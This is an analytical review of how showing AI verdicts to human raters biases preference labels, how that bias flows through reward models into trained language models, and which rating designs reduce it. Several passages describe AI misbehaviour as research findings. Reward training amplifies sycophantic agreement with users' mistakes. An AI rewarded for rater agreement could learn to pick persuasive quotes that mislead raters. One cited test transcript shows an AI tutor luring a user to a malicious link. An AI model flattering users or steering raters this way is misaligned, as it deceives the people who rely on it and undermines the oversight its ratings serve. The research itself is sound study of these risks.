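| A | 60% | +0.4 |
| B | 23% | −1.2 |

If the reward model chooses the hint, its initial ranking can become permanent. Suppose it wrongly ranks A above B. Raters see a hint for A, 60% of them choose A, and the retrained model learns a gap of +0.4 in A's favour. The next hint is therefore also for A, with the same result. If the model had initially ranked B higher, it would have kept the correct order but exaggerated B's lead.

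The same holds for any pair whose true gap is smaller than $b$ in either direction. With $b = 0.8$, these are the pairs on which unaided raters split more evenly than 69 to 31. When the gap is larger, raters overrule a wrong hint, and the model switches to the correct side in the next round.

A value of 0.8 is high compared with the recommender experiments, which would suggest only 0.2 to 0.4 for a one-star difference in displayed scores. But in Shi and colleagues' observational comparison, raters who saw Sonnet's answers had lower accuracy, by about 0.8 in log-odds, on the questions Sonnet got wrong.

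Close pairs are probably common. The 50 crowdworkers in Wu's study agreed with a public dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If all the pairs were equally difficult and everyone drew on the same preferences, that rate would imply that raters split about 67 to 33 on each pair, just inside the range where a first opinion can persist.

A real reward model learns which features of responses go with being chosen, rather than learning each pair separately, so the damage depends on what the hinted responses have in common. If a coin toss decided which response each hint favored, 41% of raters would choose A on average, almost the same as with no hint. But if the hints come from a reward model that overvalues length, they will tend to favor the longer response, and the choices of the raters they sway will then look like evidence that people prefer longer responses.

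Errors on close pairs may also be especially harmful. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, and the reward model's preference flipped on about 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps flipped it on only 23%. Hints wouldn't reverse every close pair, so their effect should be milder, but a small influence changes the majority most easily on close pairs.

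Testing on choices made by raters who saw a hint hides the problem here too. A reward model that wrongly favours A will agree with 60% of raters who saw its hint, but only 40% of unaided raters. If it correctly favours B, it will agree with 77% of raters who saw its hint and 60% of unaided raters. Either way, the test makes it look 17 to 20 points more accurate than it is. Similarly, GPT-4's F1 score rose in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* when raters had seen its labels.

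### From the reward to the model's behaviour

The next stage of training can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model produces a response $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

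where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model produces A and B equally often, and $\lambda = 0.2$. With the true gap of −0.4, the trained model chooses A over B 12% of the time. With the hinted gap of +0.4, it does so 88% of the time. The hint changed the choices of 20 raters in 100, but training turned that into a change of 76 percentage points.

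Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for raters who favour responses that agree with the user. They prove that, under light optimisation, a trait becomes more common if responses with that trait earn higher rewards on average. This depends on the average log-odds across comparisons rather than on how often responses with the trait win, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. A hint that always favours the same trait would add $b$ to that average. Training can't amplify a response the original model never gives, and it has little effect on questions the original model nearly always answers the same way.

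The researchers also tested the prediction on questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. This supports the link from reward to behaviour, but the experiment didn't vary the human ratings, so it can't show that raters caused the reward models to favour agreement.

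A developer can't tell from a reward model's scores that its training labels were wrong. Wu also used reward models trained with some labels swapped to select the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preferences, the selected responses were no better than random ones. Yet the scores the reward model gave them kept rising as Wu selected from more responses.

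### Recommenders that learn from ratings they influenced

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) calls the shift of ratings toward displayed predictions "preference pollution". Researchers simulate users to study its effects over many rounds of retraining.

*Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure, which starts with a simulated population of users, a catalogue of items and some initial ratings. In each round, some users try a recommended item and may rate it. The system adds the new ratings to its data, makes new predictions and records how well it is performing. The researchers specify what users truly like, so they know how far each biased rating is from the true one.

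*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2024) applies this approach to ratings that shift toward the displayed predictions. Over time, the bias made predictions less accurate and led users to less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionate damage, and less popular and less distinctive items were affected most. Zhou and colleagues also reported in a 2022 draft that briefly distorting the predictions for a few items had long-lasting effects on what users consumed.

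The basic version of the first model predicts the opposite, since its errors shrink every round. The results probably differ because a recommender keeps making new mistakes as it predicts ratings for items that a user hasn't tried. That resembles the version in which each refit overrates long answers. That version also reproduces the disproportionate damage. With a pull of 0.4, the final error is 1.7 times what it would be with unaided ratings, and with a pull of 0.8 it is 5 times.

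These results depend on the rules the researchers wrote for the simulated users. A recommender also influences which items people try, so some of the damage may come from a narrower choice of items. That narrowing has no exact counterpart when a developer decides which responses raters see. Zhou and colleagues also found that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to remove the bias. This finding probably does carry over to ratings of model responses, and it fits the proof that an offset common to all raters can't be detected from their labels.

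### Classifiers trained on five versions of a screen

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) used real raters and trained real models on their labels. The researchers randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of a screen for labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. All five versions covered the same 3,000 tweets. One version put both questions on a single screen. Two others put them on separate screens for each tweet, in opposite orders. In the last two, people answered one question for a whole batch of tweets, then went through the batch again for the other. Each version produced three labels per tweet, and the researchers trained separate classifiers on each set using BERT, a small and now old language model.

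| Range across the five versions | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that said "yes" | 52–59% | 27–34% |
| Agreement between majority labels from two versions | 0.63–0.74 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Agreement between classifiers trained on two versions | 0.68–0.90 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Classifier accuracy | 77–80% | 68–70% |

(Agreement is 1 for identical answers and 0 for no more than chance. Accuracy gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label.)

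The classifiers mostly agreed with one another more than the labels did, as we would expect if training averaged out some of the random disagreement among raters. But a difference shared by raters who used the same version seems to have survived. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. The single-screen raters had also been the least likely to label a tweet offensive. Each version had only one group of raters, so the study doesn't show how much two classifiers differ when only the raters change.

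The choice of screen for the test labels also affected the scores, and on one measure it mattered more than the choice of screen for the training labels. Yet classifiers did no better on test labels collected with the same screen as their training labels. Those trained on single-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language even when the test labels also came from the single screen. This limits the argument about assisted tests. A change of layout doesn't move labels toward any particular model's answers, so there is no reason to expect it to raise the score of the model being tested. Showing raters a model's prediction can raise that model's score because it pulls their labels toward its answers.

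Kern and colleagues concluded from this study that no version was clearly best. Eckman and colleagues later cited it as evidence that separate screens produce better models, which is true of most of the comparisons between the single screen and the version that asked about hate speech first.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Seeing model outputs can shift raters' judgments, but no published study appears to have traced such a shift through a reward model to a finished language model. The closest is a delivery-game study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which numbers on the screen changed people's choices, the reward learned from those choices, and the behaviour of a simulated player. But those numbers came from the game's true scoring rules and mostly improved the result. Showing raters a reward model's mistaken scores might make the result worse, but nobody has measured by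 how much.

Wu covers more of the process for language models, but a computer swapped the labels. In the same paper's human experiment, people chose a response, and a page then sometimes presented the other one as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. That suggests people have a poor sense of their own preferences, but it doesn't show how often raters record the wrong choice, because the swap came after they had chosen.

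Cost is one obstacle, as it was for McAleese and colleagues, but a basic version of the experiment would need only three groups of raters. All three would judge the same pairs, one group with a reward model's verdict on the screen and two without. The researchers would train a language model on each group's choices, then have new, unaided raters compare the models' responses. Comparing the two unaided groups' models would show how much difference to expect from chance. To test whether first opinions on close pairs persist, the researchers could use the newly trained reward model to supply the next round of verdicts.

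## Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Suggested labels, predicted scores and most critiques show raters what a model concluded. A model that checks facts also produces evidence, such as the web pages it found and the passages it relied on, and a developer can show raters this evidence without the conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

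In the experiments, crowdworkers who could search the web checked a chatbot's answers one sentence at a time. In a typical item, an answer explains why some lakes are green, and the rater judges the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority answer was the gold label.

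### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers also built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 24 out of 33 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 73%.

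The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual unaided raters on 75.1%. Taking the majority answer of the five or so people who judged each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

This made routing worthwhile. The researchers used the human majority for those 280 sentences and the AI's rating for the rest, which raised total accuracy to 89.3%. The gain from routing is

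$$\text{gain} = s\,(H - A)$$

where $s$ is the share of items that go to people, and $H$ and $A$ are the accuracy of people and the AI on those items. Here it is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, which amounts to 30 more correct sentences. People can be worse than the AI overall and still add something, as long as they are better on the items they receive.

### Ten versions of the screen

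The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people judge the routed sentences, even though people were better at judging them than it was. Each person used one of ten versions of the screen, with about 72 people per version. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, ranging from the search results alone to everything, including its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was inaccurate. All the assisted screens carried a warning that the material could be misleading.

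The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for four of the screens.

| What raters saw | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

(The approximate figures are derived from other results in the paper. One of its charts puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but 67.3% matches the other two columns and the statistical appendix.)

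Only search results with selected quotes raised raters' overall accuracy by more than chance would easily explain. They helped when the AI was right and didn't measurably lower accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong, despite the warnings. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also led raters to rely too much on the AI. A verdict on its own lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, though that drop could have been due to chance.

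The two opposed arguments caused no measurable over-reliance, but they didn't help either. They contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, so raters may have ignored them. Search results without selected quotes also made little difference, with an overall accuracy of 68.7%. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with 80 crowdworkers. People relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, but did not significantly outperform a search engine.

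The advantage of the evidence display is less certain than it looks in the table. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with unaided rating, and even if none had any effect, at least one would look this good by chance nearly a fifth of the time. The evidence display was reliably better than only two of the other eight displays, the one with two opposed arguments and the one with a verdict and confidence. The finding that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is statistically much stronger and agrees with the research on suggested labels.

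Routing also affects which display is best. Compared with unaided rating, the display with reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. The evidence display raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. If raters responded similarly to other sentences, the verdict display would give higher accuracy than the evidence display wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. A developer who tested both displays on all 1,918 sentences might choose the verdict display, then find that it performed worse on the sentences routed to people.

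Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, a far larger incentive than the £0.75 in *Bias in the Loop*, which made no meaningful difference. With the bonus, unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. The benefit of the evidence display shrank to 3.5 points with the bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. No display saved time, and showing evidence made raters considerably slower.

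### What happened when raters had more practice

To combine routing with the evidence display, the researchers needed more ratings per sentence, so they ran the evidence display again and let people from the earlier experiments take part. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and the majority answer was right 84.5% of the time. The size of that increase is encouraging, because people who see the same quotes might make the same mistakes, and voting would then help little. Using these majority answers for the routed sentences brought total accuracy to 91.3%.

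But the 89.3% for unaided routing came from an earlier wave of less experienced raters. This matters because in a later wave, with about 471 people per screen, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the routed sentences, almost as many as people with the evidence display got right in the previous run.

| Who rated the 280 routed sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI (no routing) | 87.7% |
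| First wave, unaided | 89.3% |
| Follow-up, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Later wave, unaided | 90.3% |
| Later wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Later wave, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

In the later wave, evidence made no measurable difference. The full display, with a verdict and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The later wave collected fewer ratings per sentence than the follow-up, so its lower total with evidence doesn't mean showing evidence had become harmful. Routing still helped, since every total in the table is higher than the AI's alone.

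A model of advice-taking suggests why practice would remove the benefit but not the harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of an AI's recommendation into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the distortion from how the person uses it. A novice may not know what to search for, so a good quote gives them new information. An experienced rater would probably have found the same page, so the quote adds little, but a wrong verdict can still mislead them.

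Some of the raters' improvement may have come from the displays themselves. People in the later wave could take part in several experiments, so someone rating unaided might already have learned from the AI's searches how to check a claim. If so, the evidence display may be more useful as training than as permanent help. Testing this would require comparing how well two groups of new raters did unaided, after one had practised with evidence and the other without it.

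The study has other limits. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on the same sentences they used to report the result, which tends to overstate the method's accuracy. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%, but its size on new sentences is unknown. The sentences were short factual claims, many of which a web search can settle, and nobody trained a model on the resulting ratings.

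### A broader test with less success

Rishub Jain, first author of the DeepMind study, also led two follow-ups on other tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested reading comprehension or graduate-level science, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI rater was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

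This time the researchers dropped one source on which the AI was almost always right, then chose their thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Routing reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from zero.

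The researchers also tested a top-two display, in which raters see the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. They used it only when the AI's confidence was low, which was the case for 122 questions in the test set. On these questions, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3% with the display, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

| | Unaided | With top two answers |
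|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

About two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions the AI got right, where people adopted its correct suggestions. The rise on the other questions could easily be due to chance. Taking the majority answer for each question shrank the gain to 3.3 points (from 35.2% to 38.5%), a difference of only four questions.

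Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance, because people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. But on those questions, raters who saw the display did neither better nor worse than unaided raters.

### Why the results differ

The formula for the gain from routing explains much of the difference. In the DeepMind study, people were almost 11 points better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. In the broader study, the human majority was 2.5 points worse than the AI on the low-confidence questions. Sending all 122 of those questions to people would have lowered total accuracy by about 0.3 points. The thresholds avoided this loss by assigning 93–99% of questions to the AI, which also left little room for improvement.

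Even routing that always chose the correct source would have reached only 77.8% accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This kind of routing never sends the AI's confident mistakes to a human rater, so improving the rater's screen can't correct them.

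The second follow-up, by Shi and colleagues, suggests that poor routing is a serious obstacle even when people could contribute more. Majority votes by unaided people were nearly as accurate as Anthropic's Sonnet, and perfect routing between the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings, routing averaged 0.3 points below the accuracy of the better single source, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

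The displays differed too. The top-two display showed answers, while the most successful DeepMind display showed only material for finding one. No experiment has compared the two displays on the same items, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the display. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the display's contribution could be large. On fact-finding questions, raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet did 26.3 points worse than unaided raters. Sonnet had produced those answers without searching the web, so raters saw plausible answers with no sources. Like the rest of that study, this comparison was observational.

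Showing several answers doesn't necessarily hide which one the AI prefers. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and left out the AI's confidence. Yet when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of deception transcripts, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. The rationales may have revealed Sonnet's preference. In one case, the text about the losing reply included the criticism that part of it seemed "out of place". A developer who wants to remove the verdict from a screen also has to check the wording of everything else on it.

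### Can selected evidence steer a rater?

An AI can mislead people even when all its quotes are genuine. In the lease example, a screen could show the clause on notice and leave out the one on subletting.

In the DeepMind study, raters saw evidence from a run in which the AI had reached its majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, they therefore saw the quotes the AI had collected while reaching the wrong answer. They were still right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, which is somewhat reassuring. But the margin of error was about 8 points either way, so the evidence could have lowered their accuracy on these sentences by up to 5 points.

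Steering was also probably weaker in this study than it would be elsewhere. The developers had trained the AI to look for evidence both for and against each claim, raters could see all of its search results, and its quotes had to match the source word for word. If a developer instead rewarded the AI whenever raters ended up agreeing with it, the AI could learn which quotes persuade them and mislead them much more without inventing anything.

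Choosing what people examine can also steer their judgment. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller tasks, answer the ones it was confident about and pass the rest to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten tasks about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The final answer was wrong for every transcript of possible deception in the test, but GPT-5-mini wrote those answers, so people's judgment wasn't the only possible source of error.

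Raters can also give sound evidence too much weight. Amin and colleagues analyse what happens when people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own knowledge, although both come from the same evidence. Suppose a rater thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then finds a news article that should raise the probability to 80%. If the AI recommends "accurate" because of the same article and the rater counts it as a second source, they will raise it to 94%. Showing the source makes this mistake easier to avoid, because the rater can see that the AI read the same article. But raters could still make it if the AI quoted ten websites that had all copied one press release, because the quotes would look like ten independent sources.

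A direct test of steering would be fairly simple. Jain and colleagues already had one output for each verdict from their screen with two opposed arguments. They could remove the reasoning and verdicts, then randomly assign each rater to see quotes from either the output that called the sentence accurate or the one that called it inaccurate. The difference between the two groups' ratings would be an anchoring index for evidence. If it were large, a screen could show quotes from both outputs, which would be much shorter than two complete arguments.

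### Evidence for a judgment of taste

Many preference ratings depend partly on facts, and showing evidence should carry over best to that part. Skywork AI, for example, could show its raters the passages behind each "correct" or "incorrect" mark without the mark itself. The DeepMind results suggest that new raters would then catch more of the model's mistakes than when they see the verdict, though no one has tested this on pairs of responses.

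Evidence that one reply is warmer or funnier than another is harder to define. A model could highlight a clumsy sentence without comment, but choosing that sentence already expresses an opinion about style, and the rater has no source like a web page to check it against. Xu and colleagues noticed that people followed wrong suggestions on some questions about humour or similarity between films, where unaided people might be expected to have an advantage. They found only 15 such errors across all their tasks, which is too few to estimate how easily a model sways judgements of taste but is a reason to study them separately.

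Raters sometimes lack evidence about the person who asked. Shi and colleagues included 800 pairs of replies for which they knew the original user's preference. In one pair, the user had asked about the harmful effects of music. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unaided raters. Sonnet generated an objection to the movie question, and all three raters who saw its candidate answers chose the other reply. The raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, in which the movie had presumably come up. Showing it would have given them a relevant fact without telling them which reply to prefer.

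Across the 412 test pairs, the majority vote of unaided raters matched the user's preference 46.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for raters who saw Sonnet's candidates. Guessing would match about half the time, so neither figure shows that raters could tell what the user wanted. Routing didn't help either. A model's confidence on a question of taste measures how consistently it gives the same answer, and it can consistently choose an answer that the user doesn't prefer.

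Even accurate evidence can change what raters pay attention to, as the correct numbers in the delivery game did. A panel of sources beside two travel itineraries might make raters care more about opening hours and less about whether the trip sounds enjoyable. For a developer who wants more accurate itineraries, that may be an improvement. To measure the effect, the developer could show pairs of factually correct itineraries to some raters with the sources and to others without them, then compare their choices.

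## Rating first, withholding outputs and correcting the labels

An evidence display doesn't show raters the model's answer. A developer who wants raters to see the answer can show it only after they have rated the item, hide it on some items to measure its effect, or try to remove that effect from the ratings afterwards.

### Rating before seeing the AI's answer

Raters who must answer before seeing the AI's answer have to examine the item themselves, and can then compare the AI's answer with their own. But they may stick to their first answer even when the AI is right.

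In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea and two similar ones on 199 crowdworkers, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. Some screens showed its suggestion immediately, while three others were meant to make people think first. On one, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. On another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and on the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

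| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | "Think first" screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

(The last row is derived from the other two.)

The "think first" screens more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than with no AI. They also seem to have used correct suggestions a little less, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. People found these screens more complex. The researchers detected no differences among the three screens, but with only about 50 people per screen, they could have missed some.

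Showing the output only on request is appealing for long critiques, which many raters may not need, but it makes the output's effect on ratings harder to measure. Raters who ask to see it are probably the ones who are unsure, so their ratings may differ from everyone else's for reasons unrelated to what they read.

Later experiments isolated the effect of answering before seeing the AI's output. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) recruited 240 trainee teachers in China, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's choice, and the other half contained a plausible error.

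| Plan and reason both right | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Teachers who saw the AI's recommendation before answering were 29 points more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with a 12-point difference for teachers who answered first. When the recommendation was misleading, teachers who answered first did about as well as a third group who had no AI. Answering first reduced accuracy very little when the recommendation was right, although the study was too small to rule out a loss of around 10 points.

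The benefit of rating first can also fade as soon as people see the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and could change their answers, only 43.2% were right.

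Only 10 of the 74 people in that group adopted the AI's answer, so the other 32 who were wrong chose "medium". A wrong verdict can therefore do a lot of damage even when few people accept it, and a developer who tracked only acceptance would miss most of that damage.

### Do people revise too little?

Some experts hardly revise their answers after seeing a model's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts from the start. The other eight answered first, and after seeing the verdicts they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

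The radiologists should have changed more of their answers. The AI was right on 94% of the findings and these radiologists on 90%, judged against the majority view of at least ten other radiologists. Each answer was yes or no, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the figures imply that it was the AI about two-thirds of the time. Most of the AI's advantage came from not reporting findings that were absent. Yet the radiologists withdrew a finding only 18 times, perhaps because the screen showed a red triangle for each finding the AI had detected and left the rest unmarked.

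Because so few answers changed, this group's final answers are close to unaided ratings and can serve as a baseline for the other group. The AI flagged any finding to which it gave a likelihood of at least 60%. At that threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start. It jumped by 11 points among those who had answered first, presumably because of the X-rays themselves, so the flag's estimated effect is about 13 points. Both groups took about 190 seconds per X-ray, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

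People who estimate numbers revise more. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 results from 17,296 people who made an estimate, saw someone else's and could then change their own. On average, they moved 39% of the way toward the advice, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). Moving halfway is usually reasonable, so people revise slightly too little. In *(De)Noise* (2024), people moved most of their estimates toward a machine's prediction and rarely moved away from it.

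Part of the difference may come from the answer format. A radiologist whose confidence in a finding drops from 90% to 60% after seeing the AI's verdict still answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question. The same would apply to preference raters who choose between two responses.

Answering first doesn't always matter. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the order made no detectable difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians' diagnoses improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion.

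### Which of the two ratings to train on

A developer who collects both ratings should usually train a reward model on the first. The final rating may be more accurate on average, but its errors are more likely to match those of the model whose score the rater saw. The developer can also combine the first rating with the model's score later, weighting each by its accuracy. If only the final rating was saved, the developer can't separate the rater's own judgment from the model's influence.

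The exception is a display that gives the rater a fact. If a programmer calls code flawless, then reads a critique, runs the code and watches it crash, the second rating belongs in the training data because the programmer checked the claim. Asking raters to explain each revision would help identify such cases. The developer could also send revised items to a new rater who sees the fact but not the verdict.

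Yan's results show that discarding all revisions would lose useful corrections. After a right recommendation, 19.5% of answers changed from wrong to right, while after a misleading one, 10.3% changed from right to wrong. A developer could use items with gold labels to find out which kinds of revision to keep.

Raters may rush their first answer if they know they will see the AI's answer afterward. Revealing the AI's answer on only some items, chosen at random after the rater has responded, would give raters a reason to take their first answer seriously.

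### Hiding the output on a random share of items

In a live project, a developer can measure how much showing model outputs shifts ratings by hiding the outputs on a random share of items. This is a split-ballot experiment that runs alongside the regular rating work.

Suppose raters judge 10,000 pairs of responses, and the screen shows a reward model's verdict on 9,000 of them. Raters choose the response that the model prefers on 68% of the pairs with a verdict and on 61% of those without one. The verdict has therefore shifted choices by 7 percentage points toward the model. The 95% margin of error is

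$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{9{,}000}} \approx 0.032$$

so the true shift is probably between 4 and 10 points. The next table shows how the margin depends on the number of pairs without a verdict.

| Pairs without a verdict | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | ±9.6 points |
| 500 (5%) | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 (10%) | ±3.2 points |
| 2,000 (20%) | ±2.4 points |
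| 5,000 (50%) | ±1.9 points |

Hiding the verdict on 100 pairs would not be enough to distinguish a 7-point shift from zero. Hiding it on more than 10% or 20% of the pairs adds little precision. Raters also lose the time that seeing the verdict would have saved. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation experiment, error marks saved about a tenth of the time, so hiding them on a tenth of the segments would have lengthened the work by about 1%.

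The unaided ratings also make a fair test set. In the example, the reward model agrees with people on 61% of the pairs they rated unaided, but a developer who tested it on the other pairs would report 68%.

The shift can be larger on particular kinds of response than it is overall. If one response is much longer in a fifth of the pairs, for example, the developer would have only 200 such pairs without a verdict, and the margin of error for them would grow to about 7 points. A developer who wants to check several such traits needs to hide the output more often.

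The estimate will be too low if raters learn the pattern in the model's verdicts and follow it even when they see no verdict. Keeping a few raters entirely unaided would reveal this.

### Combining AI ratings with unaided human ones

Another approach is to let the AI and the raters work separately and combine their ratings with statistics. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this without assuming that the AI is accurate. The AI rates a large set of items. People rate a small random sample unaided, and the AI rates that sample too. The average difference between the two sets of ratings on the sample is an estimate of the AI's error, which the developer subtracts from the AI's average on the large set:

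$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

Here $f$ is the AI's rating, $y$ is a person's rating, $N$ is the number of items that only the AI rated, and $n$ is the number that both rated.

Suppose an AI's scores for 10,000 responses average 5.6 out of 7. People then rate another 400 responses from the same source, and their ratings average 4.9, while the AI's scores for those 400 average 5.5. The AI's scores are 0.6 too high on average, so the estimate of what people would have given the 10,000 is 5.6 − 0.6, or 5.0. This is higher than 4.9 because the 400 responses were slightly worse than the 10,000, judging by the AI's scores.

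The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{f-y}$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the AI and people, and $\sigma_f$ is that of the AI's scores. If these are 0.7 and 1.0, the margin is ±0.07. With the 400 human ratings alone, and a standard deviation of 1.2, it would be ±0.12. People would have to rate about 1,090 responses to get the same precision without the AI.

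The saving depends on how closely the human and AI ratings correlate. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the fraction of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of them, and one of 0.8 saves about 64%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derived the same rule for comparing two systems and tested the approach on six machine translation datasets. To compare two systems, the AI needs to predict how people's scores for two translations of the same sentence will differ, so a constant bias in its scores does no harm.

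If the AI's ratings are nearly useless, subtracting its error can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the AI's ratings, and its estimates are essentially never worse than those from human ratings alone.

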